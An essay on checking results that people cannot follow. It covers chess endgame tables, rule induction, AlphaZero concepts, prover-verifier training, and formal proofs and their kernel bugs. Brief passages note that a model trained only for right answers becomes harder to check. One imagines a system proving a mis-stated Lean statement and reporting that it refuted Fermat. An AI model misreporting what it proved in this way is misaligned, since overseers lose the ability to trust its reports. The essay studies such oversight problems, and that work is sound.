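Castling can matter in composed problems. In a 1967 study by A. O. Herbstman, White is close to losing and saves the game by castling on the seventh move. A table built without castling does not contain that move, and the local check cannot detect the omission because every entry is consistent with its neighbours under the rules the programmer chose.

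## Attempts to turn perfect play into human understanding

Nobody has explained the 262-move win, but it may still have an explanation. Since the 1970s, chess players and computer scientists have looked for short explanations for the tables' moves. They have succeeded with a few small endings, usually after an expert supplied much of the explanation.

### The human window

Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes an account of a 1977 computing conference in Toronto, where Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played against Ken Thompson's table for king and queen against king and rook. The queen's side wins from almost every starting position, and masters can usually manage it against human opponents, but Berliner and Day tried repeatedly and could not win. They asked what ideas lay behind the table's defence.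 The table held only about four million positions, without any ideas, so Thompson could not tell them.

Walter Browne, then the US champion, also failed at his first attempt. After a few weeks of study he learned to win, but not as efficiently as the table. He captured the rook on the 50th move, just inside the fifty-move rule, from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves.

The account of the Toronto games comes from Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. Michie compared two programs that both play an ending perfectly. One looks up each move in a table. A person could look up moves in a printed copy of the table but would find no reasons for them there. The other program contains only the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line. A person can understand this program and check that it is right, but could not carry out the search.

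Many other programs lie between these two, storing less than the table and calculating less than the full search. Some group positions that need the same kind of move. Others divide the ending into stages, each with a goal that a short search can reach. Michie used the term "human window" for the part of this range where a person can both understand the method and carry it out. Some tasks may have no such window, and where one exists, a program written only for performance will probably fall outside it.

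Michie illustrated his concern about supervision with a Dutch steel mill. In the 1970s the Hoogovens company automated a mill that rolls hot slabs into thin sheet, and kept its operators on to override the computer if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working as intended. Then they learned to stand back, and failed to intervene when they should have. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, adds that output fell below that of mills with traditional controls. An enquiry recommended displays that would help operators predict the system's behaviour and understand its decisions, since the existing ones might show only the state of the process.

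### An expert studies a table

Michie's group also tested whether an expert could learn an ending that no one understood, two bishops against a knight. For more than a century, books had taught that the weaker side could draw by using a defensive formation published by Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz. Thompson's table showed in 1983 that the bishops win even against this formation, though they may need 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate. The table covers about 240 million positions, counting each placement of the pieces once for each side to move.

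The student was John Roycroft, editor of the endgame magazine *EG*. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) calls him the world's foremost endgame scholar. Roycroft studied the ending, and the researchers later tested his play. They concluded he had not mastered all of it but had achieved "at least partial mastery".

Roycroft's own account, in a letter to other experts, is more hopeful. He wrote that people had learned how to win through long interaction with the table, and that *EG* was publishing detailed descriptions of the method. He had also divided one of the table's solutions into five phases. With phases like these, a player knows what to aim for next but still has to find the moves.

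The letter invited thirteen grandmasters to do the same for queen against two bishops, and included a winning line of 71 moves, the longest in the table. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the rest. They may be right, but busy people also ignore requests for unpaid work for many other reasons.

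The English grandmaster John Nunn got further in the 1990s, with three books based on Thompson's tables. He looked for the positions that matter most, such as those where only one move wins or where having to move is a disadvantage, and explained them through examples instead of trying to reduce an ending to one rule. A dedicated player can learn a great deal from the first book, *Secrets of Rook Endings* (1992), but it takes more than 300 pages to cover rook and pawn against rook.

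### Accurate rules that nobody could read

Computer scientists hoped that a program could compress perfect play into a form people could understand. In 1978 Michie brought a hard chess problem to a course he was teaching at Stanford, and Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor, wrote a program to solve it. The program developed into ID3, which learns a decision tree from examples. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer, such as "lost" or "safe".

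ID3 needs a list of features, such as whether the rook attacks the knight, and a set of positions with known answers. It then works as follows:

1. It takes a small sample of the positions and builds a tree that gets all of them right.
2. It tries the tree on the other positions and collects the ones it gets wrong.
3. It adds some of these exceptions to the sample, throws the tree away and builds a new one.
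4. It repeats the process until it finds no more exceptions.

If the program tests the final tree on every position in a correct table, the tree is certain to be right for that ending.

Quinlan used ID3 to decide whether the knight's side in king and rook against king and knight would lose the knight or be checkmated within three plies. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that chess masters could take half a minute over such a position and occasionally got it wrong. ID3 built a tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds, using 715 examples and 49 features that Quinlan supplied. The tree was as accurate as the best conventional program Quinlan could write, which had taken him months, and it ran five times faster.

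However, a chess master who looked at the tree had "a total blackout" and could not make sense of any part of it. Michie's group saw the same thing with other chess problems, and industrial partners saw it in fault finding and process control. Michie thought an opaque program was acceptable for some purposes, but not for running a nuclear power station or warning of a nuclear attack. He wrote that much control software was already too hard to understand to be safe, and that programs like ID3 would make it easy to produce more.

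The tree was a short justification by some measures, since its 177 nodes replaced a large table and anyone could follow the branches to an answer. But its questions were ordered to separate the examples efficiently, and that order had little to do with how players think about the game.

### People supply the structure

Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, tried to make the rules readable. In his main test, White has a king and a pawn one move from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's turn. The program had to decide whether White can win. This endgame has 209,718 legal positions, and the masters Shapiro consulted believed nobody could write a complete rule for them.

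Shapiro's method, structured induction, begins with people dividing the question into smaller ones. He ended up with nine, each of which needed no more than seven features. ID3 then learned a separate tree for each, and every tree was a simple list in which each question either settles the matter or leads to the next. The top level fits in a sentence. White wins if it can safely capture the rook at once, and otherwise wins unless one of four things is true:

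- Black controls the promotion square.
- White is in stalemate.
- Black can delay the promotion in one of several ways.
- Black threatens a delayed skewer, which is an attack on the king that exposes the new queen behind it.

The smaller trees define the last two conditions more exactly.

At first Shapiro had no table for this ending, so experts had to supply both the examples and the answers. An exhaustive table completed later showed how accurate the rules had been at each stage. After four weeks and 101 examples, the rules were wrong on 1,918 positions, just under 1%. After another six weeks, which included training by the master Danny Kopec, only 15 errors remained. Shapiro used the table to find and correct them in less than two hours.

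Shapiro tested how much the experts' division of the problem into nine questions had helped by removing it. With the division, the final rules could be rebuilt from 61 examples. When ID3 received the same 61 examples without it, its trees were right in only 72% of positions on average, while answering "won" every time would be right in 62%. ID3 could still produce a perfect tree from 175 examples, but it was unreadable. The unreadable trees took about 15% less computation to run, which Shapiro considered a small sacrifice for rules that people could understand.

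Access to a perfect table could even make the rules less readable. Shapiro had a table from the start for a simpler ending, king and pawn against king. Whenever a feature gave a wrong answer, he could easily adjust its definition until the error disappeared, and the definitions became cumbersome and hard to follow. In the rook ending, the features had to stay close to what the experts meant, because only the experts could say what was wrong with them.

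The rules could also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In two positions where White was already checkmated, they correctly classified the position as not won for White, but they did so using tests for delays to the pawn's promotion, not the test for checkmate. Comparing the answers with the table could not reveal this, but Shapiro regarded it as a fault because the program explained its answers by listing the tests it had used.

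### Better formats and machine-made concepts

Part of the difficulty came from the decision trees. Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* used a format that starts with a default answer and adds exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. One of Quinlan's smaller problems gave a tree that would be tedious to put into words, but the new format reduced it to one sentence: the knight's side is safe unless the rook attacks along a line through the king and knight and certain distances between the pieces leave the knight without enough protection.

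Gaines's program found a solution for Shapiro's rook ending about as compact as the one built on the experts' nine questions, without being given those questions. But it still relied on human concepts, using 33 of the 36 features that Shapiro had developed with the experts, such as "Can Black renew the check to good advantage?" Some of these features needed dozens of lines of code. Gaines also found that the rare exceptions differed from those in the experts' version, and left it to chess players to work out why.

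Stephen Muggleton, who worked with Michie, wrote programs that could invent concepts. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a session with one of them, CIGOL. The user entered two positions that were illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other. CIGOL first proposed a rule that was too broad, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation, labelled "p39", that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. When CIGOL prompted the user for a better name, the user typed "adjacent".

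This worked because the user recognised the idea. A person shown a useful relation that no one has thought of before may have no name for it and no easy way to tell whether it is sound.

Matej Guid and colleagues divided the work more evenly between program and expert in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010). They chose the ending of bishop and knight against a lone king, which takes up to 33 moves to win and which good players sometimes fail to win. Their program looked for positions that its current rules could not account for and showed them to an expert, who gave a reason in ordinary chess terms. The program then learned a new rule that included this reason. The researchers used the results to write teaching material that gives the student a sequence of goals. As in Shapiro's work, a person supplied the explanations that the table showed were missing.

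### A short strategy with a proof

The clearest success is the endgame of king and rook against king. Beginners learn a method that takes more moves to win than the table's. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Ivan Bratko wrote such a method as a short list of rules. Filip Marić, Predrag Janičić and Marko Maliković proved a version of it correct in *Proving Correctness of a KRK Chess Endgame Strategy by Using Isabelle/HOL and Z3* (2015). Isabelle is a program that checks formal proofs, and Z3 is a solver that found the central steps automatically.

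In outline, White makes the first of these moves that is available:

1. Give checkmate.
2. Prepare a checkmate for the next move.
3. Use the rook to shrink the area open to the black king.
4. Bring the white king closer without enlarging that area.
5. Make a waiting move that keeps the area the same.
6. Move the rook to a safe and useful square.

The full version defines each kind of move exactly. The proof covers every legal reply by Black and shows that a player who follows the strategy always reaches checkmate. The list therefore falls within Michie's human window, and an overseer does not have to trust the person who wrote it.

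The strategy guarantees a win but not the quickest one, so its moves often differ from the table's. This works well for a player, because a slow win counts as much as a fast one if it comes within the fifty-move rule. The strategy helps less when an overseer has to judge a move that someone else has chosen. If the table gives a rook move and the strategy gives a king move, the proof covers only the king move. The overseer can play the king move instead and still win, but does not learn why the rook move is faster.

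### Concepts from AlphaZero

No table covers the whole game of chess, so researchers who want to learn from the strongest play have to study the programs themselves. AlphaZero, built by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a search with a neural network, which stores its knowledge as millions of numbers. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract new ideas from this network in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025).

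They treated a concept as a pattern in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared lines that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern that was stronger in the chosen lines. They discarded patterns that also described human games well. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if the weaker version got better at choosing the right move in new positions.

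Four grandmasters took part in the final test. They first solved a set of positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally solved new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set.

This is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman program's knowledge, but four players is a very small sample. They all went through the same stages, so practice may account for some of the gain. A move counted as "right" if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as Roycroft did, and received no rule they could check.

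*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a later study presented at NeurIPS 2025, suggests why this kind of translation is difficult. The researchers tested how accurately they could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activity in each layer of a 270-million-parameter neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the strength of the play.

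Despite the drop, the deeper layers may still hold these concepts in a form that the tests could not read. But an overseer who looked for familiar ideas there would have trouble finding them.

### Language models that show their work

Language models can write out their reasons in ordinary language, but those reasons can be hard to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

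The researchers then added a smaller model, the verifier, which learned to judge whether a solution was correct. They trained the larger model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and, in a separate role, wrong solutions that would fool it. Over several rounds, the correct solutions became easier for people to check as well. However, the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for right answers, a loss that the researchers called a legibility tax.

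To avoid losing accuracy, later researchers have tried using one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The first model then stays as accurate as before, but the rewrite helps only if it is faithful to the original. School problems all have short solutions, so results on them don't show that a model could write a checkable argument for a move that only a vast search can justify.

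## Computer-assisted proofs in mathematics

Some theorems have only proofs that nobody can read from beginning to end. Mathematicians began to argue about such proofs in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. Some critics doubted that the proof was correct, while others accepted it but complained that it explained nothing. Formal proofs have since done much more to resolve doubts about correctness than to explain why the theorems are true.

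### The four colour theorem

Any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same colour. According to Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, the problem dates to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

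Appel and Haken followed Kempe's plan, which starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering one with the fewest countries. The proof depends on a list of configurations, which are small clusters of neighbouring countries. The list is unavoidable if this smallest map must contain at least one configuration on it. A configuration is reducible if the smallest map cannot contain it. If every configuration on an unavoidable list is reducible, the smallest map cannot exist, and four colours are always enough.

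A country with three neighbours is reducible. Merging it into one of them gives a map with fewer countries, so four colours are enough for the new map. The three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the missing country. If the country has four neighbours, they may be red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it. Kempe's trick is to swap red and green throughout the connected patch of red and green countries that contains the red neighbour. If the patch does not include the green neighbour, the swap frees red. If it does, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the connected patch that contains the blue neighbour frees blue.

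Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem would have been complete if his method for countries with four or fewer neighbours had also worked for five. Kempe mistakenly thought it did. Appel and Haken used a list of larger configurations, nearly 1,500 in the final version, in place of the country with five neighbours.

Appel and Haken showed by hand that their list of configurations is unavoidable. Each country receives a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, and Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12. Fixed rules then move charge between countries without changing the total, so at least one country ends up with a positive charge. Appel and Haken went through about 10,000 cases of how this can happen and found a configuration from the list in each.

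A computer checked that the configurations are reducible. For each one, it went through every colouring of the surrounding ring of countries and tried to colour the inside to match, if necessary after swaps like Kempe's. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, counting those that differ only in the names of the colours as one. The computer covered about a billion cases in all.

In *The Four Color Theorem*, Lipton (2009) recalls Haken explaining the proof to a full room at Yale. Many mathematicians had expected such a simple statement to have a simple proof that would show why it was true, but they got programs in IBM 370 machine-level language. When Haken's son Armin lectured on the proof at Berkeley, the audience reportedly split by age, with people over 40 distrusting the computer and people under 40 distrusting the 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger group was closer to right,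 since the mistakes that readers found in the next few years were in the part done by hand. Appel and Haken repaired them.

In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's original proof, soon gave up, and wrote their own using the same approach. Their version, published in 1997, has 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge, compared with more than 300 rules in the original. A computer can check both halves of the proof in a few hours. This made the theorem much easier to confirm, but Thomas still described it as "not yet fully understood".

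An overseer who ran the 1997 programs would see that they finished without finding a problem, but would still have to trust that they did what the paper said. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research removed the need for that trust in 2004 with a formal proof in Coq, a program that checks proofs. He wrote the case-checking programs inside Coq, proved that they were correct, and ran them there.

The work also produced some understanding. Gonthier needed an exact way to represent a map and used structures called hypermaps. Casselman (2008), in *About the Cover*, cites them as an example of how making a proof rigorous enough for a computer often makes the original clearer to people. But the 633 cases remained, and nobody has explained why they all hold.

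### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the original proof as a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code. The text reduces the infinitely many arrangements to several thousand patterns of neighbouring balls, and the code rules out a denser packing in each.

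The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. After four years, the panel's leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. The referees had checked many statements and found them sound, but they had run out of energy and could not check all of the computer calculations.

The referees' 99% certainty was a judgement, and like the spot checks on chess tables, it could easily miss a single error. One false inequality among thousands could allow for a denser packing. The full proof did not appear in print until 2006.

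Hales had already announced the Flyspeck project in 2003 to remove the doubt, and it completed a formal proof in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the proof took about 20 person-years of work and runs to about 500,000 lines.

Hales and 21 colleagues describe a computer-checked proof in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015). A computer can check the main argument in about five hours, but that argument assumes three other claims that need heavy computation. One of them, a large collection of inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team proved most of the theorem in one program, HOL Light, but used another, Isabelle, to list the possible patterns. An overseer therefore has to trust both programs and confirm that the claim proved in Isabelle is the one assumed in the HOL Light proof.

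Correctness was the main issue here. The referees could follow the strategy of the proof, but they could not be sure of its many calculations, which no one wanted to understand one by one.

### How a proof assistant works

Coq, HOL Light, Isabelle and Lean are proof assistants, programs that help people write formal proofs and check every step. Most of them use a design Robin Milner developed in the 1970s, in which only a small part of the program, the kernel, can accept a statement as a theorem.

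In HOL Light, a theorem is a type of data that only the kernel can create. The kernel has a few axioms and about ten basic rules, each of which makes a new theorem from existing ones. For example, applying the rules a few times to "A" and "if A then B" produces the theorem "B". The rest of the program can call the kernel to apply a rule, but it cannot create the theorem "B" directly.

Writing a long proof one basic rule at a time is impractical, so users rely on programs called tactics to look for the steps. A tactic might simplify an equation, try every case, or search a library of earlier results. A faulty tactic can fail or prove something other than what the user wanted, but it cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel still checks every step.

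Lean, now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, divides the work slightly differently, with tactics building the whole proof as one piece of data that the kernel then checks. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, call this "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms" and consider it a natural fit for AI because the check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. Engineers use the same design to prove that software meets its specification.

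A short kernel is easier to inspect. HOL Light's has fewer than 500 lines, according to *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof*, and its creator, John Harrison, has also checked it with other proof assistants. But kernels can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

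The false proof also passed an old version of nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. That version had an unrelated fault at the point the proof exploited. Nanoda's developers had fixed the fault a week before the Lean bug was found, so an overseer with the latest version would have caught the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied that part of Lean's design. The Nalimov chess tables had the same weakness because their checker shared code with their generator.

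De Moura's team released a fix within an hour of the report. A specialised AI from OpenAI then found several more mistakes in the kernel, all of which were caught by nanoda, an independent kernel. Two independent kernels are safer than one, but a strong system that looks for faults in both may find an invalid proof that both accept.

A user can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. To save time, Lean lets a proof accept the result of a compiled program, so the compiler must be correct too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case in which compiled code and Lean's own logic disagreed about whether a string was empty, and this contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof showed an extra entry for the compiled program, which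 would have made an overseer who read it suspicious.

### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. It is easy to make a mistake here, for example when formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

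Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is an integer greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a short Lean version that covers all "natural numbers" instead. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so this version is false and easy to disprove, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A system asked to settle the statement could prove its negation and report that it had refuted Fermat. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, would correctly accept this one, but the proof would have nothing to do with Fermat's question.

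A mathematician who knows Lean would see this mistake at once. Lean also has a tool, Comparator, that checks that a proposed proof establishes the statement the overseer supplied and uses only axioms the overseer permits. This prevents the system from proving an easier statement instead, but it doesn't help if the overseer's statement is wrong.

The Lean code released with a paper sometimes leaves out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena estimates that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" might have assumed it did.

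Definitions can take much longer to read than the statement that uses them. The Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, takes a few lines to state in an advanced textbook. A recent Lean version relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library does not yet contain. An error in any of them could change the meaning of the Lean statement.

### Whether a person must be able to survey a proof

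In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's proof had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a person can check each step. No one has done this for a billion cases. Mathematicians believe the result because they trust the computer and its programs, and Tymoczko pointed out that this trust rests on experience, like the beliefs of an experimental physicist.

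Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius named Simon. Simon at first publishes ordinary proofs, but later he sometimes says that a proof is too long to print and that he has checked it himself. His results always seem to hold up, so the others start to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was an argument of the same form, although people have better evidence for trusting computers.

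An overseer who accepts an AI system's answers because of its record is much like the Martians. A formal proof would help considerably. If Simon had to submit proofs that a 500-line program could check, the other Martians would have to trust the program and the machine it ran on, but no longer Simon.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary mathematics already depends on experience. Anyone who accepts a long sum believes that the person who did it was careful, and few readers repeat every calculation in a paper. Paul Teller argued the same year that being surveyable helps people tell whether something is a proof but is not part of what makes it one.

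Mathematicians already took much on trust in proofs written by people, such as the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. According to Scientific American (2015), the proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat trust and consensus as part of its history. Mathematicians announced that the proof was complete in 1983, but a known gap remained until 2004, when a further 1,221 pages closed it.

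A computer-checked proof is also better evidence that a theorem is true than a referee's approval. Referees get tired, skip steps that look routine, and tend to trust famous authors. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before a serious gap came to light. The gap took another year to repair.

These replies answer Tymoczko's worry about reliability well. But someone who surveys a proof usually learns why the theorem is true, and may be able to use the idea elsewhere. Checking the proof with a kernel doesn't give anyone that understanding.

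### The formal proofs of 2026

For decades, formal proofs took so much work that few theorems had them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by its language model, Claude. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of copies of Claude, working together, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, 26 times the length of the Kepler proof. According to a technical report from Anthropic, the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

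That line is easy to read, and it requires a, b and c to be positive. A comparison confirmed that it matches the version in Lean's main library, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. But Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory while checking the proof, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to finish.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem changed little about what mathematicians believed, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem by then. It is also not a line-by-line check of the published literature. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the proof with the papers it draws on. Some intermediate theorems cover only the special case that the proof needs, and others use different definitions from the papers. Asher found no mathematical errors, but the comparison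 shows that a formal proof can establish a theorem without confirming everything in the papers behind it.

The company Axiom Math took on the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof was much less secure. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the problems the work exposed were small, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as significant.

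The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps show that the list of simple groups is complete. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof depends on a false assertion. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, attributes the proof to Walter and gives PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, as one counterexample to the assertion. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, and repaired the argument with a new theorem. The Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification are both true, but experts had relied on a faulty proof for 40 years.

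The proof's correctness was therefore at stake, unlike that of Fermat's Last Theorem, and formalizing the proof exposed an error that a generation of specialists had missed. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every step.

The part people have to read is much shorter than the proof, but still long. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, or one line for every 7,700 in the whole project. They include the definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. When he wrote in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

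A proof that the kernel accepts is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a faulty definition had left out a sporadic group, the statement would be false and no proof would exist. A definition so loose that it admitted extra groups would be harder to notice, because it would make the theorem easier to prove and the kernel would accept the proof.

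### Solving problems and understanding them

A week after the announcement about Fermat, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would spend years simplifying until they fitted in a textbook. If AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, solutions arrive much faster than anyone can simplify the ideas in them.

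The declaration describes a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Solved problems used to be a fair measure of understanding, but a powerful system can solve them without adding to anyone's understanding. More formal proofs would not resolve the signatories' complaint, which would stand even if every solution were correct.

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, had argued in 1994 that the controversy over the four colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof and reflected a desire to understand it. In an essay on mathematics and AI, Collas (2026) quotes Thurston's phrase for what mathematicians produce, "human understanding".

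Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the declaration to age badly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of understanding and proof have always changed. The classification was already too much for any one mathematician to absorb, and a community may learn to interpret AI proofs in the same way. This could well happen for the most important results, but it took decades for the classification, and the people who explained that proof had also written it.

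Readers may also learn from an unchecked written argument. OpenAI announced in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down under an applied force, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. The Lean proof establishes its own statement but gives no assurance about the written proof. An AI that translates a flawed argument into Lean may repair or replace it without the paper's readers knowing. This matters more to someone who wants to understand the result than to someone who only wants to use it.

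The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have started to test directly whether authors understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each paper needs a video in which an author explains it. *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the talk, but one of them must give it, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

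The video does not test correctness, and authors may not use it to correct an error or supply a missing proof. It is also not a very strict test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a talk that an AI wrote and reviewers cannot ask questions during a recording. Reviewers do not have to watch it, and they may be short of time, since STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Still, the rule requires evidence that at least one person can say why the result is true, which no kernel can supply.

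## Logic solvers whose proofs fill terabytes

Appel and Haken wrote programs to check the cases of a single theorem, and Hales and Ferguson did the same for another. Many researchers now translate such problems into logic and give them to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that works out whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Engineers use the same solvers to check chip designs and look for security flaws. Some of the solvers' proofs fill hundreds of terabytes, which is too much for anyone to read, but a small program can check every step.

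### Only one answer is its own evidence

A SAT solver takes a formula, which is a list of clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, such as "x or not y", and holds if at least one is true. The solver either finds values for the variables that make every clause hold, or reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning no such values exist.

Most modern solvers combine guessing with deduction. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows and guesses again. When its guesses lead to a contradiction, it adds a new clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. It continues until it finds a solution or reaches a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guesses.

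Anyone can check a solver's solution by putting the values into the clauses, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no values to check. That answer is often the one that matters most for safety, for example when an engineer asks whether an attacker has any way into a system. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) shows that solvers sometimes give this answer wrongly. One test required Z3, a widely used solver that also handles numbers and sets, to find a set that contains 0, lies within {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four elements when joined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} qualifies, but Z3 reported that no such set exists.

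### A contradiction in four clauses

A solver can support the answer "unsatisfiable" by logging each clause it learns. Philipp's smallest example has two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each of the four ways to set x and y makes one of these clauses false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. With hundreds of variables, nobody could try every setting, but a log can still be short enough to check. The log for this formula adds clause 5, which is just "x", and clause 6, the empty clause, which can never be true because it contains no alternatives.

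To check a new clause, the checker sets it to false and applies unit propagation. Whenever all but one of the alternatives in an earlier clause are false, it sets the remaining one to true. If this process makes every alternative in an earlier clause false, the new clause cannot be false while the earlier ones are true, so it follows from them.

- For clause 5, the checker supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails because both of its alternatives are false. So x must be true.
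- For clause 6, there is nothing to suppose. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. The formula contradicts itself.

The same log fails if the formula lacks clause 2. Setting x to false and y to true then satisfies the other three clauses. To test clause 5, the checker sets x to false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, but no clause fails, so the checker rejects the step.

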